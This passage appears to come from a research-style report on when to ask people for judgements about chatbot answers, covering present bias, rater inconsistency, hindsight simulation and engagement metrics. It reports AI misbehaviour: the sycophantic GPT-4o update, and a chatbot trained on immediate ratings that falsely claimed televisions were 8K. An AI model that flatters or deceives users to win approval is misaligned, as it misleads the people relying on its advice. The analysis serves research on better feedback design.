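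De Oliveira and Jacobson attribute the gap to mistaken beliefs. Among the uninformed choosers, 34 percent thought their friend was less patient than they were and 22 percent thought the friend was more patient. Other participants saw how patient the recipient claimed to be before they chose. The gap disappeared when these participants chose for friends and remained at about 2.5 minutes when they chose for strangers, although the gap for strangers was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that information helps is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself, because the improvement for friends was not statistically significant and recipients' stated patience did not predict what others chose for them.

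Other researchers have found the opposite. De Oliveira and Jacobson cite an experiment by Kölle and Wenner in which people showed less present bias when scheduling work for others than for themselves, and several studies in which people made more patient choices about money for others. De Oliveira and Jacobson also didn't design their own experiment to separate present bias from ordinary discounting. A developer therefore can't assume that raters are more or less short-sighted than users, and has no general correction to apply. It could instead ask a sample of users to judge the same pairs of answers as the raters and measure the difference.

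### Five reasons a judgement may shift

Even when one person judges the same thing twice, a change in the answer can have at least five causes.

| Cause | Pattern to expect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Choices move towards the option with the sooner benefit as lead time shrinks, and move back when it lengthens | Decide which lead time is wanted and collect choices at it |
| New information | Judgements move after people learn something, whatever the lead time | Give everyone the information first, or ask after it arrives |
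| Tastes changed by exposure | Judgements drift with use, and the drift remains when lead time returns to what it was | Record past exposure and ask again from time to time |
| Unstable or absent opinions | Answers to the same question scatter, even at the same lead time | Repeat some questions and let people answer "no preference" |
| A different question | Judgements follow the wording, scale or screen | Ask the same question both times |

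New information is probably the easiest of these to mistake for present bias, because it also arrives with time. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* describes a two-week trial in which a browser extension asked eight people to rate each chatbot conversation when it ended. The extension asked again when it detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. People rated 71 of 182 conversations a second time. Their trust in the answers changed, mostly downwards, which they attributed to checking other sources or going back over their options. This is weak evidence of a general pattern, because only eight people took part and trust was one of six qualities they rated, with a p-value of 0.045. The trial varied only the rating delay, so it would not have detected an effect of lead time.

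Exposure can change raters as well as users. Users may grow used to a warm assistant, and Lambert and colleagues ask whether labelling many examples in a row shifts a rater's own preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions also shift raters' preferences for as long as the conditions last. This is a hypothesis they haven't measured, but they explain why collecting more labels might not help. Suppose rested raters prefer a plain answer to a soothing one 60 percent of the time, exhausted raters do so 40 percent of the time, and exhausted raters produce four-fifths of the labels. The plain answer then wins 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44 percent of comparisons. A million more labels from the same workplace would only make the estimate of that 44 percent more precise, because a larger dataset averages out random errors but not a bias that most raters share.

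Sometimes two records differ because they answer different questions, not because the person changed their mind. A watchlist entry may mean "remind me that this exists", while pressing play means "I want this now". Answers within a single survey can also differ because people read a word differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Repeating the question won't reveal this, since a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently. Developers have to ask raters how they understood the question, or replace the word with narrower ones such as "accurate" and "complete".

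### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how often people give conflicting answers. They used two public datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful various requests were. Both use scales of about 100 points. They used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more.

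By this measure, 240 of 673 pairs (36 percent) in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The figure for PRISM is less certain. The main text gives 136 of 683 pairs (20 percent), but an appendix that uses the same cut-offs gives 24,138 of 43,933 (55 percent). The larger figure fits better with the paper's finding that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56 percent of their own similar pairs.

Many of these pairs are not real contradictions. Of the 136 in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses, so in about half the pairs the rater had scored two different responses. In PluriHarms, four of the seven prompt pairs contained noticeably different requests. In one pair, one prompt was about school records in general and the other was about children's personal details. Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to rate one prompt in each of these four pairs as more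 harmful. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases were people who rated that prompt higher by more than 15 points.

More convincing evidence comes from 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real opinion to report, mostly because the exchange was a greeting or a simple fact. In another 14, they thought the rater had formed a view on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. The 44 cases were selected for their large score differences, so they don't show how common each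 type is among all labels.

Wording alone can also shift judgements in one direction. Two PluriHarms prompts asked, in different terms, how to manipulate a nuclear reactor while overriding its safety systems. The first received an average harm score of 80 and the second 65. Someone who collected ratings for the first prompt and then for the second a week later might have mistaken the 15-point drop for an effect of time.

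Ghafouri and colleagues tested how raters who score similar prompts inconsistently affect the majority verdict. For each person and each type of harm, they calculated how much the person's scores varied within the type, then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A low ratio means the person scored prompts of the same type similarly. They then simulated panels of five raters, in which a prompt counted as harmful if the majority scored it above 50. When they removed the raters with high ratios, the verdict changed for 18.6 percent of prompts.

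That result shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the remaining raters are more accurate. An appendix reports that verdicts changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of raters voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. It doesn't compare these results with those from a randomly chosen half, which would also change some close verdicts. The ratio is also flawed because prompts about the same type of harm can differ in severity, so a rater who distinguishes mild requests from serious ones gets a higher ratio than one who marks everything on the subject as harmful. This could partly explain why the more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. The abstract describes the 13 points as the effect of removing inconsistent raters, but they are the gap between the two halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall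 average by only about half as much.

These results suggest how much disagreement to expect when lead time stays the same. People scored what was in front of them every time, so lead time can't explain why their scores varied, and the results aren't evidence of present bias. Any claim of present bias needs evidence of a shift beyond this expected disagreement.

Developers can measure this background disagreement cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater 5 to 8 percent of items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5 percent of a $5,000 job adds $250.

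Response times could also help identify weak opinions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a psychological model in which a person weighs two options until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. This tends to happen sooner when the person has a stronger preference, so a slow choice suggests that they liked the two almost equally. The paper reports that the usual preference datasets don't yet record response times. Its method also assumes that everyone has the same threshold, but a rater in a hurry has a lower one. Without some other check on effort, a careless answer could look like a strong preference.

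### A test for present bias

To isolate the effect of lead time, a developer has to keep everything else the same. Suppose a company wants to know whether students who use a chatbot for homework prefer full solutions or hints. Present bias might lead them to choose full solutions, which save effort immediately, over hints, which help later, in the exam. The company recruits 400 students and shows them all the same homework problems, with the same sample answers in both styles. On the first Monday, every student chooses a style for a session the following Monday.

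A week later, before any session begins, the company asks the same question again. Half of the students, picked at random, choose for a session that starts immediately. The other half are the control group and choose for a session a week later, with problems of the same kind, so their lead time is one week on both occasions. A random draw decides which of a student's choices takes effect, so that every choice matters. These counts are invented:

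| | Chose full solutions on the first Monday | Switched from hints to full solutions | Switched from full solutions to hints | Chose full solutions on the second Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second choice for a session starting immediately (200 students) | 80 | 42 | 10 | 112 |
| Second choice again a week ahead (200 students) | 80 | 18 | 12 | 86 |

In the group choosing for an immediate session, 52 students (26 percent) changed their minds. These changes can't all be attributed to present bias, because 30 of the controls also changed their minds. The better measure is the net movement towards full solutions, which was 16 percentage points in the immediate group and 3 points among the controls. The difference is 13 points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 4 to 22). New information, exposure and unstable opinions should affect both groups about equally, and everyone answered the same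 question.

The control group follows the same reasoning as Halevy's experiments with money. He had students choose between an immediate payment and one a week later, then offered them the same choice four or five weeks afterwards, with the earlier payment again immediate. If their answers differed, their preferences had changed with the date, not with lead time. Halevy calls preferences that don't change this way time invariant. He also proved that a time-invariant person is time-consistent if and only if they rank near and distant pairs of rewards alike. Researchers who compare near and distant choices on a single day and conclude that people will change their minds are assuming time invariance.

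Even the 13-point difference might not be present bias. Students know how tired they are when choosing for an immediate session, but can only guess when choosing for next week. *Time Preferences*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, gives the usual reply that changes of mood should push choices in both directions, whereas present bias pushes them in one. The slides also point to work that challenges this reply.

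*Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that moods alone can produce a one-sided shift. For example, people might each have a 20 percent chance of having overeaten by the time a snack arrives. Those who have overeaten prefer the healthy snack by 5 units, and the rest prefer the unhealthy one by 1 unit. In advance, the healthy snack is better on average, by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 units, so everyone chooses it. On the day, 80 percent switch to the unhealthy snack, even though everyone is time-consistent.

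Strack and Taubinsky prove that this problem is widespread. When the options lie along a scale and each person prefers those closest to some favourite point, comparing advance and later choices can rule out time consistency only if people always reverse their ranking of some pair, which they rarely do. The problem also affects estimates of beta. In another of their examples, people plan to do half of a task in the first period but do 45 percent on average, roughly as in Augenblick and colleagues' study. These choices imply a beta as low as 0.15 or as high as 8.17, depending on what people learn about the work, when they learn it, and how quickly the work becomes tiresome.

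A company can reduce the problem by asking students for both choices on the same evening, say two hours before a session and again as it starts, when they already know most of what they will know about their mood. This only works if present bias is mainly about the next few minutes. The company can also ask how strongly people prefer one option. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show that researchers can identify time inconsistency when they can measure the strength of people's preferences in terms of something whose value to the person doesn't change between the two choices, such as money paid far in the future.

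Suppose the units in the snack example are dollars due in six months. In advance, each person would give up 20 cents to keep the healthy snack. On the day, a fifth of them would give up $5 to keep it, and the rest would give up $1 to get the unhealthy one. The average is still 20 cents in favour of the healthy snack, even though most people have switched. If the average had moved towards the unhealthy snack, moods could not explain the change, provided people had judged their chances of overeating correctly. In the homework test, the company could ask each student for the smallest payment, due in six months, that would persuade them to accept the other style, and then compare how the average changed in the two groups.

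No published study, at least since 2025, appears to have randomly varied lead time in preference labels for language models. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* cites general research on discounting for its premise that raters are short-sighted, but does not compare labels made at different lead times. Without such a test, a developer who corrects chatbot labels for present bias has to guess the size of the effect and, for paid raters, even its direction.

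## Choosing when to ask people for a judgement

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Four days later it started withdrawing the update because the chatbot had become sycophantic, telling users whatever would please them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

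The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It did not report how much each change contributed, so the episode is weaker evidence against immediate ratings than it first appears.

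The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that it felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company gave more weight to the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. According to a summary by the technology site The Decoder, the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the version won its A/B test because people came back to it more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic.

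The timing of a judgement therefore matters for release decisions as well as training labels. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that both shape a model in much the same way. If a company releases only updates that keep more users coming back, the model will drift towards whatever brings people back, even if no reward signal measures it.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In the later account, it also promised to test for sycophancy when deciding on releases, give hands-on testers more say, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B results looked good.

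The latest public follow-up on long-term satisfaction appears to be OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). It says that the company has changed how it uses feedback and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness. It also says that OpenAI checks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which the company takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. None of these posts says how much weight long-term satisfaction now gets, how OpenAI measures it, or how many weeks count as long-term.

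### What people can judge on the spot

A thumbs-up or a choice between two drafts during a conversation has practical advantages over a later rating, because the developer knows which response it refers to and the user still remembers what they were trying to do. These ratings work well for faults that people notice immediately, such as an answer in the wrong language. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is less informative, because someone who has just received bad advice in a warm tone often cannot yet know that it is bad.

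Asking at the end of the conversation helps a little. By then the user can tell whether the chatbot cleared up an early misunderstanding, but they still haven't acted on what it told them.

Who gives the rating may also matter. After the GPT-4o episode, the AI newsletter Interconnects suggested that sycophancy probably results when the person who writes a prompt also labels the answers. But a separate rater would know less about what the user needed.

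Ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, give some idea of how people's judgements differ once they have acted. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used a language model to classify conversations by their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting a message to an ex-partner. Anthropic reports that, among conversations users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share fell below average when users appeared to have acted on the advice or adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own. But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated the conversations favourably.

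These results don't show that anyone changed their mind, because they compare different conversations. The people who rate conversations may also not be typical users. The exception makes sense because someone who still believes the conspiracy theory has no reason to give the chatbot a low rating. Waiting for the consequences improves a rating only if the person recognises those consequences.

### Showing people the outcome first

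Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose letting people see the consequences of a conversation before they rate it. Real consequences can take a long time and may harm someone, so the researchers simulate them. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their shopping example, it has five steps:

1. A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution asks a chatbot about three models. The chatbot can see a table of their features, but the customer can't.
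2. The customer buys one of the three or leaves without buying.
3. A language model simulates what happens next. For example, the customer gets the television home and finds that it isn't 8K.
4. An evaluator compares two such interactions, knowing how each one ended, and picks the better.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these preference labels in the usual way.

Training on immediate feedback leaves out the third step, so the evaluator has to guess how the purchase will turn out. In the training experiments, language models played the customers and the evaluators. They produced 10,000 training comparisons each for shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on courses.

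Liang and colleagues describe the difference between the two kinds of rating with two quantities. The foresight value of an interaction is the benefit that the user expects after talking to the chatbot. The hindsight value is the benefit that the simulator expects. In simplified form:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_s b(s)\,EU(s) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s p(s)\,EU(s)$$

$s$ is a possible state of the world, such as "television A is 8K", and $EU(s)$ is the utility the user can expect in that state, given what they go on to do. $b(s)$ is the user's probability for each state, and $p(s)$ is the simulator's. The chatbot can influence $b(s)$, but not $p(s)$ if the developer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's input.

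Suppose none of the three televisions is 8K. The study's scoring gives a customer −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how close its price is to the cheapest suitable one. An honest chatbot says none is suitable, so the customer buys nothing and scores 0. A dishonest chatbot says television A is the cheapest suitable one, and leaves the customer 90 percent sure of it. The foresight value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so an immediate rating would favour the lie. The hindsight value is −1, so a rating given after the outcome would favour honesty. A model that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate feedback behaved this way, falsely telling a customer that two televisions were 8K.

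They then tested two chatbots on 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with simulated hindsight. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

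| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings don't distinguish the two chatbots. The gap of 0.05 is tiny compared with the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was about 1. Yet people who used the first chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. A company that ran an A/B test on satisfaction at the end of the chat would have concluded that the two chatbots did equally well.

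In this study, hindsight meant learning one fact that settled whether the purchase was a mistake. No single fact settles whether advice about changing careers was good, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages.

Hindsight simulation corrects mistaken beliefs but not present bias. The two formulas use the same utilities and differ only in their probabilities, so if the user's beliefs already match the simulator's, the two values are equal however impatient the user is. The viewer choosing between the two films already knows that the documentary will be more rewarding later, so they would learn nothing new from a simulation of both evenings. The simulation also takes only a few minutes, so the documentary's later benefits would still be in the future when the viewer gave a rating.

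The simulator doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to rank the user's options correctly. Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the chatbot can't influence those mistakes and so gains nothing by distorting the user's expectations. That holds for the prediction of each outcome, but the chatbot still influences which product the customer buys. Suppose the simulator estimates a 30 percent chance that television A is 8K, when the true chance is zero. Buying A then has a hindsight value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is below 0, so training still favours the honest answer. If the estimate is 70 percent, buying A is worth 0.4 and training favours the false claim. Ranking the options correctly is much easier with televisions, whose features are on record, than with jobs or relationships.

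### Asking again over weeks of use

Some effects of a chatbot appear only with repeated use, so simulating a single purchase would not reveal them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied such effects in an AI that behaves as though it wants to be the user's friend. It jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences and gradually confides in the user.

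The researchers controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal calculations to make it warmer or subtracted to make it more formal. They varied the amount to create five versions, from cold to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for four weeks, with a five- to ten-minute conversation every weekday. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the AI had been. The analysis of engagement and likeability covers 37,556 observations from 1,996 people.

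In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training systematically overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour.

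The evidence supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that people's preferences reversed. The warm versions were still ahead after four weeks. If the trend had continued in a straight line past the end of the study, the two would have drawn level after about twelve more sessions. Participants gave every rating straight after a conversation, so their judgements changed because of exposure, not because of a change in the rating delay. Exposure is one of the causes that an audit has to distinguish from present bias.

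The warm and formal versions were rated about equally helpful from the beginning, and this didn't change over the month. A developer who asked about helpfulness in the first session would therefore have learned as much about the two styles as one who waited four weeks.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist quoted by Fortune, guessed that people prefer flattering answers when they compare two side by side but hate flattery when it is everywhere, which would make the reaction to GPT-4o an effect of exposure. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest another explanation. People in their study liked moderate warmth best and rated the warmest version lower, so the GPT-4o update may have been too flattering from the start. Users rejected it within days, which fits either explanation.

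The warm versions became less appealing, but people stayed just as attached to them. People who used them reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. The sadness increased over the month, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Across all versions, 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. This makes return visits, one of the measures OpenAI watches, hard to interpret. They reflect weeks of use, but they could rise because people are attached to a chatbot they no longer enjoy much.

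Sycophancy didn't wear off in the same way. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, often about a possibly unwise step they were considering, such as ending a friendship.

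People consistently rated the sycophantic chatbot as more understanding and more helpful than the others, and they felt more understood by it as the three weeks went on. Repeating the same questions would have made the chatbot look better and better. The researchers found a problem only when they asked about the rest of people's lives. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered the measure as exploratory, so another study should confirm the finding before anyone relies on it.

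In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles briefly and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic style was chosen by 54.6 percent, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than those who chose another style to say that theirs gave the most useful advice. A developer who asked people which style they would like to keep talking to could easily take their answers as judgements of quality when they reflected comfort.

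### The costs of waiting

The most obvious drawback of asking for a rating late is that many people never give one. Kirk and colleagues kept 89 percent of their participants to the end. Ibrahim and colleagues kept 84 percent of those with a chatbot, helped by a bonus for finishing. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day trial with OpenAI that only 1,394 of 2,539 participants completed. The researchers analysed 981 after removing those with too little use or missing surveys. An ordinary product would probably do worse, because its users have no study to finish.

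Dropout can also bias the average. Suppose that 60 of a chatbot's first 100 users would score it 80 and the other 40 would score it 40, which gives a true average of 64. A month later, 90 percent of the satisfied users answer a survey but only 30 percent of the dissatisfied ones do, because most of the others have stopped using the chatbot. The average of the answers is now about 73, although nobody has changed their mind. A developer can reduce this error by following up with everyone who started using the chatbot, including those who stopped.

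People who regret following advice may be especially hard to reach. *Who's in Charge?* found signs that the AI had led someone to act against their own values in 0.018 percent of conversations, and treats that as a lower bound because people may never return to the chat to report it. A developer that waits for complaints will miss these people, so it would have to contact a random sample of users instead. But asking people about a breakup or a resignation weeks later intrudes on their privacy.

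Late ratings are scarce even when everybody answers. Kirk and colleagues' participants each rated about 19 conversations, but could give only one rating of the month as a whole. Ibrahim and colleagues found a difference in social satisfaction of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 390 people in each group, by the same standard as in the earlier film calculation.

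Memory also fades. Someone who stayed in a bad hotel may remember the hotel but forget that the chatbot warned them about it. The developer can show the original conversation next to the question. Luck can still affect the ratings, since good advice sometimes turns out badly and people may blame the adviser. Bad luck should average out over many users, which is another reason late ratings require more people.

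A late rating is also hard to trace to a particular response. A person who has 20 conversations in a month, with ten answers in each, sees 200 answers. If they then score the chatbot 70, the developer can't tell which answers led to the score, and labelling all 200 with 70 would reward the bad answers along with the good. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to different versions of a model, so they could attribute any difference between the groups to the version. Ratings after weeks of use are therefore better suited to deciding which version to release than to labelling single answers.

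People's tastes may change because of the system they are judging, and this is the hardest problem to correct for. In Shi and colleagues' trial, the share of people who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. The trial randomly assigned topics, and the preference for AI rose by nearly 12 percentage points among people who talked to ChatGPT about personal matters but barely changed among those who kept to impersonal topics. The passage of time alone can't explain that difference.

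People's preferences can change quickly with use. In two other experiments by Shi and colleagues, people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. Some of this difference came from new information, because participants found the AI more supportive than they had expected. A developer who asks only after a month can't tell whether the product suits its users or whether they have adapted to it. Asking before first use as well, and giving some users a different version, would show how far their tastes have moved, but not whether the earlier or the later taste deserves more weight.

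### Matching the moment to the task

Developers should generally ask for a rating as soon as the person has seen what makes the answer good or bad. Before then the person would be guessing, but with a longer wait fewer people respond and their ratings are harder to trace to the answer.

| Task | When to ask | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, tone or format of one answer | During the conversation | Which of these two do you prefer? |
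| Code, calculations and facts | After someone has run or checked the answer | Did it work? |
| Purchases, bookings and recommendations | After the outcome, or after a simulated one if the relevant facts are on record | Would you make the same choice again? |
| Personal decisions, such as leaving a job | Weeks or months later, from a random sample of users | Knowing what you know now, was the advice sound? |
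| A chatbot's personality, companionship or emotional support | Before first use and after several weeks, with versions assigned at random | How do you feel about the chatbot, and how are things going with the people in your life? |
| Help that trades ease now for a benefit later, such as homework | Before the session, far enough ahead that the easy option isn't yet tempting | Which kind of help do you want when the session starts? |

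The evidence for asking later is strongest for purchases, where Liang and colleagues compared ratings from before and after the outcome. No one has yet run a comparable experiment on personal decisions, so the evidence there is weakest. For every task, developers should keep collecting immediate thumbs-downs, because they quickly reveal faults that might otherwise go uncorrected for a month.

Homework needs a different approach because a student who asks for the full solution may know that a hint would help more. If the company asks again after the exam, the student may say that they should have taken the hint, but by then they know their grade, so the company can't tell whether they regret giving in or are reacting to the grade. If the student chooses between a hint and the full solution a week before the session, the grade can't influence the choice, and the company can act on it when the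 session begins.

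## Reading clicks and viewing time when users are of two minds

Services have plenty of logs of what people clicked and watched, but few can ask every user a week ahead what they want, or a month later how things turned out. The logs are hard to interpret because a long session may come from someone who valued every video or from someone who couldn't stop.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a service to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may love crisps, or may have hoped the host would move the bowl out of reach. A well-meaning host who goes by how fast the crisps disappear will refill the bowl in either case. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore assume a service whose only aim is its users' happiness, and work out how it can still go wrong by treating viewing as a measure of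 value.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In their model, a person watches a stream of items, such as short videos, and two selves share the decision whether to continue. The impulsive self reacts only to the item just watched. If that item appeals to it, the person goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides, taking into account what the rest of the session is likely to offer. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app.

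The model needs four numbers:

- $p$ is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- $v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while that interest lasts.
- $W$ is the value of whatever else the person could do in the time one item takes.

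A session has two parts. During the first, the reflective self is interested. The person watches one item, then a second with probability $q$, a third with probability $q^2$ and so on, for an average of $1 + q + q^2 + \dots = 1/(1-q)$ items. Each item brings a net gain of $v - W$.

During the second part, the reflective self has had enough, but the impulsive self may carry on. It adds one item with probability $p$, another with probability $p^2$ and so on, for an average of $p + p^2 + \dots = p/(1-p)$ extra items. The reflective self gets nothing from these and loses $W$ on each. Expected utility $U$ and expected session length $L$ are therefore

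$$U = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad L = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $U$ is negative, the person stays away and both figures are zero. $U$ includes only the reflective self's gains and losses, which is both a modelling choice and a judgement about whose preferences should count.

Suppose $v$ is 3, $W$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.5, and the service gradually shifts towards more moreish videos.

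| Moreishness ($p$) | Items the person wanted | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The service measures only session length, which triples while the person's utility falls to zero. When $p$ rises just above 0.8, the person quits. An engineer raising $p$ in small steps would see sessions lengthen steadily and then the person leave without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only $p$ varies, the content that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility.

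Moreishness can benefit users, because more tempting videos may also be better. Suppose that each item's value $v$ rises with its pull $p$, so that $v = 3 + p$. Utility peaks at about 4.2, when $p$ is 0.29 and the average session lasts 2.4 items. Sessions keep getting longer until $p$ reaches 0.85, where people watch an average of 7.7 items and gain nothing. A service that maximized viewing by raising $p$ would therefore help its users at first and then harm them.

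### Why session lengths can't settle the matter

More detailed records of session length wouldn't solve the problem. Every session consists of one item, plus those that interest adds and those that impulse adds, so swapping $p$ and $q$ leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. If $p$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0.5, people watch 6 items on average and their utility is 0. If the two values are swapped, people still watch 6 items on average, but their utility is 9.

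Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the content that maximizes session length is worse for users than the best content available, then either it tempts them more strongly to keep consuming, or it holds their interest for longer while giving them less value per item.

Longer-lasting interest can reduce utility even without a lapse of self-control. Suppose a repair site replaces a short, clear tutorial with a long series. Nobody watches on impulse, so $p$ is 0, but $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and $v$ falls from 3 to 1.5. People now watch 4 items instead of 2, and their utility falls from 4 to 2. They stay because they still need the answer. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) describes the same conflict with a chatbot that charges by use, where an engineer wants a quick answer but the company earns more from a long conversation. Asking such users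 to choose in advance would not help them, since their preferences never changed.

Engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. If $p$ never exceeds some maximum $m$, and every item's average value is within $d$ of a typical value $v_0$, then a service that maximizes session length costs the user at most

$$2dL^* + \frac{m(v_0+d)}{1-m}$$

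where $L^*$ is the session length with the best content for the user. Suppose $v_0$ is 3, $d$ is 0.1 and $L^*$ is 2. If $m$ is 0.05, the loss is at most 0.56, out of a utility of about 4. If $m$ is 0.5, the limit rises to 3.5, which guarantees the user almost nothing. A library of reference articles might meet the first condition. A feed of short videos probably wouldn't, so the service needs evidence from outside its session logs.

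### Checks a service can run

One check is to ask people after a session how satisfied they were and plot their answers against the session's length. The table shows the expected utility of sessions of different lengths, again with $v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.5$.

| Items watched | $p$ = 0.2 | $p$ = 0.5 | $p$ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
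| 10 | 18.0 | 6.5 | −2.3 |

If $q$ is larger than $p$, long sessions mostly reflect interest, and satisfaction eventually rises with length. If $p$ is larger, long sessions mostly reflect impulse, and satisfaction eventually falls. A curve that rises and then falls, as in the last column, suggests content that is valuable but hard to stop using.

A rising satisfaction curve can't show whether more moreish content would make people better or worse off, because it compares sessions with the same content. In the middle column, satisfaction rises with every extra item, yet these users would gain one unit of utility if $p$ fell to zero.

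It is also better to ask users "Was this session worth your time?" than "Did you enjoy it?", because utility here accounts for what they gave up by not doing something else. If users reported only how much they had enjoyed the session, the figures in the last column would be 3.0, 4.2, 6.4 and 7.7, and would not reveal the problem.

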